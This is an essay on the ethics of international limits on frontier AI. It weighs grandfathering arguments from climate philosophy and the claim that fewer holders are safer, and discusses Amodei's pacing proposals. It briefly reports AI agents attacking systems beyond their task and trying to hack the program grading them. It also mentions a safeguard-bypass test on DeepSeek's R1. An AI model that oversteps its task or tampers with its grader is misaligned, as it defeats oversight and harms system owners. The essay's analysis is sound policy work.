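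A trained model is a better candidate for Lockean ownership than an emission right, because developers build models on purpose and so the by-product objection does not apply. Kamminga's argument also fits AI better than oil. Frontier models would not exist if particular companies had not made them. Most of the people who built them are alive, and many still work at those companies, so there is no need to credit a whole civilisation.

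Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, disputes how much of a model its developer made. Williams relies on a 2025 analysis by Kandpal and Raffel, who estimated that the training material would be the largest cost of a major model if developers had to pay people to produce it. They reached this result even with assumptions that would understate the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by a factor of 400. Williams infers that the material accounts for most of a model's value and that the companies' own work is incidental by comparison.

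That inference is too quick, because an input can be very expensive to replace and still add only part of a product's value. Public text also can't explain why some developers are ahead, since their rivals can use much of the same text. But people all over the world wrote the text, including people in countries that a limit would shut out, which seems a good reason for them to share in the benefits of the models but a weaker reason to take the models away.

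A safety limit also rations something that developers did not make, the amount of risk that the world is willing to bear. Suppose that governments accept at most a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that AI causes a catastrophe, and that each frontier developer adds a chance of 1 in 5,000. There is then room for about five developers. If five companies are already at the frontier, the limit excludes a sixth even if it would be just as careful. The five companies did not create that room by making their models. As in Hickey's account of absorptive capacity, the scarcity depends on a standard of safety and on what everyone else is doing, so a lone developer would have had plenty of room.

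A Georgist would let the leaders keep the value their engineers added and charge them for the scarcity. Without a limit, the latecomer in the worked example would match the leader's present system after 1.4 years. A ten-year acquisition ban would protect the leader from this competition for another 8.6 years, and the income from those extra years would come from the ban, not from anything the leader built.

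Schuessler's objection is less damaging here than in the case of climate. If a year of AI risk passes without a catastrophe, it uses up none of the next year's allowance. Open-weight models are an exception, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once it is published, and it adds to the risk in every later year. A leader that has published many of these has in effect used up some of the allowance for later years, although publishing models is also among the most useful things a leader can do for latecomers.

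### Keeping a model and keeping others out

A right to keep a model does not by itself include a right to stop others from building one. Nozick's examples are useful here because he defends private property more strongly than Bovens does. Nozick imagines a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and sets the terms of sale. Nobody has a complaint, since everyone else can still get the same chemicals. The researcher resembles a developer that trains a model on public text and then restricts access to the model.

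But Nozick thinks patents should not stop people who independently invent the same thing from using or selling it. He also thinks patents should expire after roughly the time somebody else would have needed to make the invention without knowing about it. After that, the patent deprives others of something they would have had anyway.

An acquisition ban prevents this independent invention by forbidding latecomers to build a system even with their own chips, staff and data. On Nozick's account, a leader's ownership of its own model cannot justify that. Only the safety argument can, and its proponents have to explain why a model would be too dangerous in a latecomer's hands when the leader may keep a similar one.

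Nozick's rule for patents also suggests that an exclusive claim could last roughly as long as latecomers would have taken without learning from the leaders. The lag is 1.4 years in the worked example and some months between the best American and Chinese developers in December 2026. These figures are probably too low, because latecomers learn a lot from what leaders publish. But the claim would still be likely to last years, while a halt might last for decades.

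Nozick adds that those who forbid an activity because it might endanger others owe compensation to the people the ban disadvantages. If governments accepted this principle for AI, a latecomer that gave up building frontier systems for everyone's safety could claim compensation from the leaders, even if the leaders had done nothing wrong.

### Whether early development left others worse off

The Lockean claim also depends on how the leaders got ahead. In some ways they left enough and as good for others. Training on public text does not use the text up, and latecomers can build on published methods, download open-weight models and pay to use many of the closed ones. Williams replies that AI companies damage the commons, because machine-written "slop" burdens the communities that maintain it. This damage is real, but it affects leaders and latecomers alike.

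Chips are a harder case. The United States restricted sales of the best ones to China, and in 2025 it planned quotas for most other countries. This may have been permissible by Nozick's standard, since his medical researcher may also refuse to sell. But American developers can less easily credit their lead entirely to good stewardship when their government restricted some rivals' access to chips.

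People can also lose from AI without losing access to it, for example when it takes over their work or strengthens a rival's army. Bovens's condition that nobody may be worse off seems to cover these people. Nozick's narrower condition covers people who can no longer use what somebody has taken, but not sellers who lose business to a new competitor. Leaders would therefore do better under Nozick's version.

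The risk of catastrophe matters most, and it may have grown over time. The earliest language models, like the first steam engine, presumably endangered nobody. Scher and colleagues thought that running the systems of August 2025 was still safe enough. If they were right but later models were not safe, then by Bovens's reasoning leaders would have a good claim to what they had in August 2025 and a much weaker one to what they have added in the sixteen months since. They could not plead ignorance about their newest systems either, because by the summer of 2026 hundreds of their own employees had publicly asked for ways to slow down.

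In the worked example both countries gain 14 points a year. If the leader is at 100 now, it was at about 81 in August 2025. The latecomer, now at 80, was at about 61. How much of the 20-point lead the leader may keep depends on the source of the danger:

- If systems become dangerous above a certain level, say 81, the latecomer has not yet crossed it and did nothing wrong by advancing from 61 to 80. The leader has a good claim to only about one point of its lead.
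- If the danger comes from the number of developers near the frontier, the latecomer's progress also added to it. Returning both countries to their positions in August 2025 would restore the full 20-point gap.

Bovens treats emissions more like the second case, since he counts the recent growth of emerging economies among the illicit expansions. For AI, the choice is open. Nobody can say with confidence when the danger starts, and the leaders in AI development will prefer a late date.

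Even a good claim to existing models would weaken if the latecomers' loss became severe. Bovens's test therefore depends on whether lacking frontier AI is more like lacking a boat licence or lacking industrialisation. A country's loss may be modest if it can buy reliable access to the best models. If it cannot, and most of medicine, science and industry comes to depend on these models, its position would be closer to that of a country with no emission rights.

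Access that a leader can cut off at will would probably not be enough. Hickey draws on interpreters of Locke who think that people have a right to means of survival that others cannot arbitrarily take away. Locke also held that people with no other way to survive have a right to others' surplus. A leader gives up little by letting a foreign hospital use a medical model, so a refusal would be hard to defend on Lockean grounds if patients had no alternative.

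Finally, leaders would have to remain good stewards. For an AI developer, this would presumably mean guarding its models against theft and running them safely, and a developer that failed at either would lose its claim sooner. Even a careful developer could not rely on its early work forever. After a halt of twenty or thirty years, most of the people in charge of its models would have had no part in building them, so their position would be much like that of the surfing heir.

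## The argument that leaders lose more by giving up what they have

Carl Knight considers what people would suffer by giving up what they have, whereas Lockean arguments concern how they came to have it. A family that has built its life around two cars suffers more from a fuel ration than a family on the same ration that has always cycled to work. The extra suffering is a transition cost, the loss from cutting back from a level of use one has come to depend on. If transition costs matter morally, those who used more in the past have some claim to more in future, whether or not their past use was justified.

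### Knight's case for moderate grandfathering

In *What is grandfathering?*, Knight takes the moderate view that past emissions always count for something, but other considerations may outweigh them. This falls between a strong view, that only past emissions count, and a weak view, that they only break ties. He compares his view to the case of someone who gets a thrill from every bet, and so always has a reason to gamble, but should still turn many bets down.

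Knight also distinguishes two justifications for counting past emissions. An intrinsic justification, such as Bovens's Lockean argument, holds that emitting itself earns people a right to continue. An instrumental one holds only that giving more to high emitters serves something else of value, such as human welfare. Knight accepts the instrumental kind. He writes that if a new ice age were coming and scientists wanted more carbon in the air, it would be just to give high emitters extra rights as an incentive. The case for grandfathering therefore depends on whether it serves something of value in the circumstances.

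Knight rejects the instrumental argument that each tonne of cuts hurts a high emitter more than a low emitter. Among rich countries, he thinks, high emitters usually still have cheap ways to cut emissions that low emitters have already used. The argument would also prove too much. Suppose one emitter produces 6 tonnes and another 3, and together they must come down to 6. If every tonne of cuts hurt the high emitter more, the low emitter ought to make most of the cuts, and the high emitter's share of total emissions would grow.

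Knight's own argument is to start from zero and ask who benefits most from each tonne allowed. Suppose the same two emitters must come down to a combined 5 tonnes, and each already has a right to 2. Without the last tonne, the high emitter has to cut by two thirds, from 6 to 2, while the low emitter has to cut only from 3 to 2. Since they were equally well off to begin with, Knight concludes that the last tonne does more good if it goes to the high emitter. The high emitter then has 3 tonnes and the low emitter 2, although the high emitter has made the larger cut.

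### A worked split

This conclusion assumes that cutting back hurts in itself, over and above the loss of whatever the emissions provided. A small model shows how much depends on that. Two equally rich countries used 10 and 2 units of something and must now share 8. Each gains the square root of its allotment, so every extra unit helps a little less than the one before. Each also loses 0.1 for every unit it has to cut. If the high user gets *x* units and the low user gets at least its old 2, their total welfare is

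√*x* + √(8 − *x*) − 0.1 × (10 − *x*).

The total is highest when a little more would do equal good in either country, which happens when 1/(2√*x*) + 0.1 = 1/(2√(8 − *x*)). The high user then gets about 5.5 units and the low user about 2.5. With no transition cost, the best split is 4 and 4.

| Split (high user and low user) | High user's welfare | Low user's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 and 1.3, in proportion to past use | 2.25 | 1.09 | 3.34 |
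| 5.5 and 2.5 | 1.90 | 1.58 | 3.48 |
| 5 and 3 | 1.74 | 1.73 | 3.47 |
| 4 and 4 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 3.40 |

The best split gives the high user more than twice as much as the low user, down from five times as much. Keeping the old proportions is the worst of the four options, even worse than ignoring the past. The best split depends heavily on how much harm each unit cut does. If that harm were 0.02 instead of 0.1, the best split would be about 4.3 and 3.7. The size of past use makes no difference in this model, so a country that used to have 20 units would get the same 5.5. Knight seems to assume that each further unit cut hurts more than the last, in which case a country with more to cut would get somewhat more.

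### Four theories of justice

Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, argues that one doesn't have to be a utilitarian to accept this. He claims support from four theories, and the worked split shows how each could arrive there:

- Utilitarians want the greatest total welfare, so they would choose 5.5 and 2.5.
- Egalitarians want people to be equally well off. Equal allotments would leave the high user at 1.40 and the low user at 2.00, so they would choose about 5 and 3.
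- Prioritarians care most about whoever is worst off. In the simplest version they make that party as well off as possible, which again leads to about 5 and 3.
- Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough. If enough is a welfare of 1.5, equal allotments leave the high user short, and it needs at least 4.3 units.

Sufficientarianism gives grandfathering the least secure support. If a welfare of 1 is enough, both countries have enough under an equal split, and sufficientarians have no reason to depart from that split. Knight concedes this for views that set the threshold at escaping severe poverty. He replies that few people think justice ends there, and that whatever principle they use above the threshold will probably favour some grandfathering.

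The egalitarian argument faces the well-known problem of expensive tastes. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines Louis, who deliberately acquires a costly taste and then needs more money than other people to be equally happy. It seems wrong that others should pay for this. Many egalitarians therefore favor compensating people only for needs they did not choose. Knight thinks most high emitters would still qualify, because they grew up with their habits, or formed them when few people understood climate change, before the 1990s, or live where they cannot get to work without a car.

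Dworkin's own test is whether people would rather be without the taste. Knight expects that many drivers would, once fuel became expensive and the damage obvious, much as many smokers disapprove of their own smoking. This claim is more speculative, and he acknowledges that some drivers are proud of how much fuel their cars use.

### Basic needs first

Knight does not think that rich countries should get more than poor ones. He gives some weight to rich countries' claims based on past use, but he assumes that poor countries will receive whatever emission rights they need for their development, and that this need outweighs almost any such claim.

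Suppose that, in the worked split, the low user is poor and gains twice as much from any given allotment. The best split is then about 2.4 units for the rich country and 5.6 for the poor one, compared with 1.6 and 6.4 if there were no transition cost. Past use raises the rich country's allotment by half, but the rich country still gets less than half as much as the poor one.

The argument therefore works best among rich countries. In 2009 Australia emitted 18.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and Germany 9, at similar incomes. A common limit of 6 tonnes would have required cuts of 67% in Australia and 33% in Germany. Knight suggests something like 8 tonnes for Australia and 4 for Germany, or cuts of 56% and 44%. A lower income also strengthens a country's claim. Poland and Britain emitted about the same per person in 2008, but Poland had roughly half the income, so Knight would give it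 a clearly larger entitlement. A lower income does not always outweigh past use, though. Italy is poorer than the United States but emitted far less per person, and Knight finds 5 tonnes for Italy and 7 for the United States much more plausible than the reverse.

E-International Relations' *Legitimate Expectations about Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves* describes defences like those of Bovens and Knight as "overwhelmingly rejected", but its evidence is thin. Two of the three works it cites appeared before either Bovens or Knight had published a defence, and the third is by Rudolf Schuessler, who himself defends a temporary form of grandfathering.

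### Bad luck and broken plans

Schuessler argues in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering* that the citizens of industrial countries suffered a shock around 1990. They learned that they had to change their way of life drastically when their economies already ran on fossil fuel. Schuessler regards this as brute bad luck, meaning bad luck that does not result from a gamble they chose. According to Kamminga, Schuessler thinks communities should "buffer" people against such shocks, provided that everyone in the world has a right to basic resources and opportunities.

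Schuessler thinks buffering should give fairly affluent people time to adapt before the full burden falls on them, but he does not think they are owed compensation. Industrial countries could therefore reduce their emissions in steps, with each country cutting by the same percentage of its emissions in a year such as 1990. People need less protection as they adapt, so Schuessler's argument stops applying once they have had a reasonable time to adjust. Knight's argument could in principle apply for as long as high emitters find it harder to live on less.

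Someone who takes a job far from home, or buys a house that only a car can reach, is assuming that they will be able to go on emitting at about the present level. In *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice*, Lukas Meyer and Pranay Sanklecha (2011) ask whether this expectation can be legitimate even though, as they accept, the present level is unjustly high. They estimate that equal shares under a safe limit would require people in rich countries to cut their emissions by 82–95%.

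The expectation must at least be a reasonable prediction, which means that people are right about how things stand now and have no good reason to expect radical change. Meyer and Sanklecha then ask whether it is morally permissible to act on the prediction. Ignorance is no longer an excuse, because people could have known that emissions were too high since 1995, when the UN's climate panel published its second report. There is also no reasonable disagreement about whether emissions must fall. But one person who gives up flying makes practically no difference to the climate and may lose a career. Meyer and Sanklecha think this can make it permissible to carry on, though not to waste energy where a more efficient light bulb would do.

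Governments may still impose the cuts, but they should count the disruption as a harm and choose the least disruptive solution that works. Meyer and Sanklecha (2014), in *How legitimate expectations matter in climate justice*, argue that frustrating legitimate expectations significantly harms people. Hopster (2025), in *The Weight of Legitimate Expectations in a Just Climate Transition*, adds that an expectation may become less justified over time and that new circumstances can override it. Plans that people made before they knew about a danger therefore deserve more protection in the first years of a limit than decades later.

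### AI systems already in use

These arguments apply most naturally to AI that people already rely on. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, Wells and Park (2026) describe a day in the life of a fictional nurse, based on the experiences of real nurses. She deals with at least eight kinds of AI in a twelve-hour shift. One sets work schedules, and she cannot find anyone on staff who can overrule it. A hospital like that could not switch off all its AI overnight without putting patients at risk.

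Workers who rely on AI may also lose skills. Hospitals have begun introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement as they use more AI, according to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026). If the safeguards fail and a treaty later takes the AI away, patients could be worse off than if the hospital had never bought it. That would be a transition cost in Knight's sense. A company that has dismissed its translators or a tax office that can no longer process returns by hand would face a similar one.

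Israel's restrictions on AI tools in hospitals are a partial test of this argument. After the Health Ministry imposed them, staff moved to personal devices, which created new privacy problems, according to physicians and AI experts who spoke to Hadar (2026) for *Israel blocks hospital AI tools*. This suggests that the tools were hard to give up, but it doesn't prove that patients would have suffered without them, because people also get round rules for convenience.

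Other hospitals have given up AI tools willingly. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reports that health systems are dropping tools that patients ignored or that their main software supplier had made redundant. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) describes hospitals that decide how to turn a tool off before they launch it. Transition costs therefore vary widely, and a careful buyer can keep them low.

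Many hospital tools, such as the cameras that detect falls, are probably far from the frontier, so a limit on frontier AI would not affect them. For the others, the loss is the difference between the system a hospital uses now and the best one it could still legally use. If a smaller model writes slightly worse summaries of patients' records, that loss is small.

The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids most of these costs because it lets owners keep running old models. Under a stricter treaty, governments would have to weigh the costs against the danger from those models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which governments shut down one AI system, delete every copy, and then restrict the size of new training runs. If a system were that dangerous, its users' transition costs would be a reason to help them replace it rather than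 to let them keep it.

Dependence on AI is also recent. Knight's best examples are childhood habits and towns laid out for cars, which take decades to change. Most doctors and nurses working in 2026 trained before today's AI systems existed, and many could probably return to older methods with some practice. In the worked split, weaker dependence like this corresponds to a loss of 0.02 per unit instead of 0.1, which brings the result close to equal shares. The claim will get stronger if governments wait, because people who remember how to work without AI will retire.

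### How long an exemption should last

Giving a hospital time to retrain its staff seems right, though exemptions for existing users often last longer than lawmakers intend. Huber (2011), in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*, describes how the United States set strict pollution standards for new coal power plants in the 1970s and exempted old ones until their owners modified them. Lawmakers expected many of the old plants to close soon. Owners kept them running because new plants had become so expensive, and fought for decades over which repairs counted as modifications.

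A fixed date leaves less to argue about. American owners of old underground storage tanks had until December 1998 to upgrade or close them, and could be fined up to $11,000 a day for running a tank that did not comply. Even so, government auditors estimated in 2001 that more than a quarter of tanks did not meet the rules, so a deadline also needs inspectors to enforce it.

An AI treaty could easily repeat the mistake made with the coal plants. If it let owners keep a large model until they replaced it, but banned new models of the same size, they would have a strong reason to keep the old one running even after someone designed a safer one. A hospital using such a model could instead have, say, three years to move to a permitted system, with public money to help.

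### Training stronger systems

Nobody depends on a system that does not exist yet. If a ban on new training runs lets a hospital keep its present AI, its patients lose only the treatments that a better system might have made possible. That loss may be great, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives such forgone benefits as the reason most proposed limits are meant to end at some point. But patients in latecomer countries lose the same benefits, so this loss gives leaders no special claim to continue.

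AI companies could reply that they built data centres and hired staff on the assumption that training would continue. By Meyer and Sanklecha's standard, that assumption had to be reasonable when they made it. It was easier to defend in 2023 than in December 2026, now that the heads of several laboratories have called for a slowdown. Even if the assumption was reasonable, governments would not have to let the companies keep training. Huber distinguishes relief that gives people more time from relief that gives them money, and a government could pay a company for part of its idle equipment. The company could also use much of that equipment to run existing models.

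Some training is needed to keep existing systems usable. A hospital's model, for example, may need correcting when doctors find a flaw or the recommended dose of a drug changes. Transition costs are a reason to permit small updates of this kind, but not to let developers use that permission to make the model much more capable.

### What latecomers go without

Suppose a hospital in a leading country loses an AI system that saves 100 lives a year, and a limit prevents a hospital in a latecomer country from ever getting one that would also have saved 100. The deaths are equally bad. The leader loses more only if its doctors have forgotten how to manage without the system and additional patients die while they relearn. If, say, 10 more patients die this way, the leader's special claim is based only on those 10 deaths.

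Knight can agree with this. In the worked split, both countries' gains count equally, and only the loss of 0.1 per unit favours the high user. But it is easy to overstate the leaders' claim by counting everything they would lose and ignoring what latecomers would miss. Latecomers do not see what they are missing, and their hospitals will not publicly object to the lack of a machine they never had.

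Two hospitals can also run copies of the same model. If the model is safe enough for the leader's hospital to keep, transition costs are no reason to withhold it from the latecomer's hospital. Those costs would matter in dividing something scarce, such as a limited number of chips for running models. On Knight's own view, a poor latecomer would then come first if it needed the chips for basic medical care. Past use would count most between countries that are about equally rich, such as the United States and Germany, and less between the United States and China, which has a much lower income per person.

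### Dependence after a warning

The philosopher Axel Gosseries thinks people should not be able to claim protection for a dependence they built up after others had warned them, if they ought to have seen that their position was obviously illegitimate. For example, men who lose promotions when their employer stops discriminating against women cannot demand compensation from the women. A reviewer of Knight's second paper suggested a harsher comparison, to a slave owner who wants compensation for lost income.

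Knight has two replies. The first is that some men lose more than others when discrimination ends, and they could still have a claim on the men who lose less. The second is that most individuals are not responsible for what their country does. A slave owner sees the suffering he causes every day, while the harm from driving to work is remote and spread over the whole world. Knight admits the issue is not clear-cut.

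For AI, these replies are a much better defense of users than of developers. A nurse has little say over which systems her hospital buys, and a patient has less. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a few people in each decide when to start. In July, their own employees clearly warned those people in a public statement. Meyer and Sanklecha's excuse for the driver, that staying at home does nothing noticeable for the climate, doesn't apply to a frontier developer, which could reduce the risk considerably by stopping. Schuessler's excuse doesn't apply either, since a company that trains a stronger model after such warnings is taking a gamble.

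*The Problem of Legal Transitions* supports the same distinction. It argues that citizens have duties to help reform unjust laws and that these duties are heavier for people with more wealth, education or skill, so when a reform makes things more just, grandfathering is justified only under certain conditions. Few people have more wealth and skill to prepare for a limit on AI than those who run the leading developers.

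Still, a patient whose treatment depends on a recklessly built system needs it as much as any other patient does. Knight makes a similar point about luxuries, arguing that it may be right to let people continue something they should never have started if stopping suddenly would hurt them badly. The exemption could cover the hospital's use without letting the developer sell the same system to new customers. Governments could also measure dependence as of a date before the treaty talks began, so that a developer could not enlarge its country's claim by signing up more hospitals during the negotiations.

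## The argument that fewer holders are safer

If a hospital in a leading country may keep a model because its patients depend on it, a hospital elsewhere could reasonably have a copy too, unless copies are dangerous. Suppose every additional country with frontier AI makes a catastrophe more likely, for people in Lagos as much as for people in San Francisco. Latecomers would then have their own reason to stay out, even if the leaders had done nothing to earn their position and would suffer little by giving it up.

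### How danger can grow with the number of holders

Suppose again that each developer adds a 1-in-5,000 chance of catastrophe a year. If a second developer is close behind the first, both may skip tests to release their next models sooner. If this doubles the risk from each, the total is 4 in 5,000, four times the risk from one developer alone. Each new holder is also another place from which somebody could steal a model, and another owner who might use it in an attack.

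The gap between developers matters as well as their number. A developer two years behind puts little pressure on the leader to hurry, so people who make this argument often ask for a large lead rather than a monopoly. But a lead over other countries relieves only part of the pressure, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also compete with one another.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 applies similar reasoning to nuclear weapons. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a device before the baseline date of 1 January 1967, and its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The American political scientist Joseph Nye defended this arrangement in "NPT: The Logic of Inequality" (1985). He argued that nuclear war would be more likely if every state had the bomb, and that states now without it would be among the victims, so they can reasonably accept some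 inequality.

For Nye, that acceptance depends on how the nuclear states behave. His book *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) lists five rules for them:

- Self-defence is a just cause, but a limited one.
- Never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons.
- Minimise harm to innocent people.
- Reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term.
- Reduce reliance on nuclear weapons over time.

A state that threatened its neighbours with the bomb to win a trade dispute would break the first two rules. The last rule means that nuclear states may not treat their privilege as permanent. The treaty also commits its members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, though non-nuclear states have long complained that little has come of this.

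These rules fit AI fairly well. The one large difference is that an AI system in everyday use may do things nobody ordered, whereas a stored warhead does little harm unless somebody launches it or has an accident with it. An AI leader would therefore have to show both that it will use its systems with restraint and that it can control them.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

The best-known recent version of the argument comes from Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has improved much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading their work.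 The damage was small, but Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet.

His September essay proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in this order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
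2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, so far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

Companies would keep training models under this plan, but they would spend more time on safety, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that coordinated pacing would provide time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

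This promise relies on a rule about how far to slow down. In a passage quoted in Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026), Amodei says that American companies' slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. If they slowed by more, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. Amodei argues, in a passage that Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) quotes at length, that those projects would run the safety risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they avoided these, he argues, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

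In the worked example, a leader that stops completely keeps its lead for 1.4 years. If it halves its growth instead, the other country catches up after 2.9 years, when both are at 120. The leader would have reached 120 in 1.4 years at full speed, so the delay is again 1.4 years. The leader can delay by a total of 1.4 years before it loses its lead, however it spreads out the slowdown.

A leader that wants to slow down and stay ahead must therefore slow the latecomer as well. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei opposes chip sales to China and asks Washington to withhold chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad. He also wants to stop unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. If such measures cut the latecomer's growth from 14 points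 a year to 10, the leader could also slow to 10 and keep its 20-point lead.

The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), reports two further conditions from the September essay: any agreement with China must have strict verification, and global pacing should protect the lead of the United States and its allies in the near term.

Amodei kept to this position in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. It describes the third step as seeking coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls in place. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei responds to the worry that China would take advantage of American caution by saying that there are other ways to restrain China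 and that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He also backs three bills on export controls.

In December, Amodei was a little more open to a halt. He would support a pause if it were global, verifiable and included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). But he doubts that such an agreement would last and prefers national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation, according to *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026).

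### What Anthropic wants a larger lead for

In May, Amodei's company had made a fuller case for staying ahead of China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted quickly on smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. It gives three main reasons for wanting that lead.

Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that need. A government could also deploy a new military capability within weeks. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model before an American one did, the model could have helped China break into American infrastructure.

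The remaining reason is the pressure of a close race, in which companies may release models without prudent testing and governments may hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also cites evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, used a common technique for bypassing safeguards on a version of DeepSeek's R1, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

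These differences are large, and they matter more for open-weight models, whose users can remove any safeguards. But the DeepSeek test measured whether a model helps people who want to misuse it, not whether its developer can keep it under control. Both figures also describe the situation in 2025.

In Anthropic's preferred scenario, China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for capabilities like those American companies release in 2028. Democracies would use the time to set rules for frontier AI. Some of the other benefits have little to do with safety. American AI would be the backbone of the world economy, Chinese companies would hardly compete for customers outside a few autocracies, and Washington would gain leverage over Beijing on trade. As with the AI Diffusion Framework, a latecomer has no safety reason to accept these American advantages.

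Anthropic also expects talks with China to go best while the United States has a large lead. This makes some sense, because a country that expects to fall further behind gains more from a freeze than one that expects to catch up. Bauschard points to a danger in such a lead. A 2025 report by FP Analytics warned that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became lasting.

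The tone of the argument may also make negotiation harder. A policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), says it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after being called a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, though it concedes that the study did not cover political leaders. Neither Anthropic nor its critics have a precedent close enough to AI to settle whether a large lead helps or hinders talks.

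### Holding back, keeping and going further

The claim that fewer holders are safer can be used to argue that latecomers should hold back, that leaders should be allowed to keep what they have, or that leaders should be allowed to go further. It supports these conclusions to very different degrees.

This argument most directly supports holding back. If another frontier developer would add to everyone's risk, it has a reason not to start, and that reason applies equally in India, Brazil and China. The reason is weaker if the latecomer would stay too far behind to put pressure on anyone, or if it had safer methods than the leaders.

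If two holders are safer than three, and one is safer than two, then none would seem to be safest. Anyone who would let one or two leaders keep their systems has to explain why those leaders reduce the danger from others by more than they add themselves.

One possible explanation is that the leader's AI can help defend others. Amodei argues in his November essay that carefully built AI is among the best tools against AI that is built carelessly or used maliciously. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and with its help Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Firefox users everywhere benefit from those fixes, so latecomers can gain from a model they do not have. However, they depend on the leader to choose what to fix.

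A lead also protects against cheating. Suppose the leader in the worked example keeps its score of 100 and the latecomer secretly resumes training at 80. Inspectors would have 1.4 years to notice before the latecomer drew level. If both had the same score, a cheat would be ahead at once. But a leader that secretly trained for a year would reach 114 while an honest latecomer was still at 80. Leaders that keep their systems for this reason should accept stricter inspections than anyone else.

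Safety is the weakest argument for letting leaders go further, because they will reach any dangerous level first. If that level were 114, the leader would reach it in a year and the latecomer in 2.4 years. The swarm that Amodei fears could appear within 6 to 12 months would most likely come from a company at the frontier, and a limit that applied only to latecomers would not prevent that.

Amodei's main reason for continuing AI development is that China would otherwise pull ahead. That reason would no longer apply if China had accepted a global limit and inspectors could verify its compliance. His support for a verified freeze suggests that he accepts this. Some doubt about verification would remain, but keeping chips and staff ready to resume training if China broke the agreement would be a better response than continuing development.

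### Conditions on keeping a lead

A trustee must manage property for other people's benefit, account for what they do with it, and give it up if they manage it badly. A leader that keeps its models because this is safer for everyone is in a similar position. Unlike an owner, who may use property as they like, a leader whose only claim is safety may not use its models to pressure other countries over trade, because doing so does not make anyone safer.

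Nye's rules suggest that latecomers could also ask leaders to use their systems for defence and for shared benefits such as medicine, and to work each year to lower the risk from the systems they keep. Latecomers could also ask for a date when the arrangement would end unless they renewed it. If somebody found a way to make a model safe in anyone's hands, the reason for keeping it from latecomers would disappear.

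Someone also has to check that the leaders do these things. Toda's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to an earlier proposal by Amodei, argues that the power to certify dangerous systems, and to restrict them where necessary, should belong to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition. Toda would give the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central part in setting testing standards. The MIRI draft falls far short of this, since its veto over surprise inspections could let the leaders block checks on themselves.

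### Whether leaders can judge their own safety

The people who say that their own lead makes the world safer also profit from it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow. At the time, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. In a summary of that piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf also disputes Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

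An interested party can still be right. Many of the employees who signed the July statement on pacing presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. Amodei's November essay also partly answers Karpf's point about penalties. It calls for mandatory testing and for the government to have the power to block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside the company. This would make an American company answerable to the American government, but it does less for a latecomer, because one part of the leading country would be supervising another.

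The leading companies' record also weakens the argument. Shultz calls it "patently untrue" that American companies are carefully preventing their systems from disobeying instructions, and notes that OpenAI disclosed six more cases of concerning behaviour within days of the September essay. Amodei himself writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

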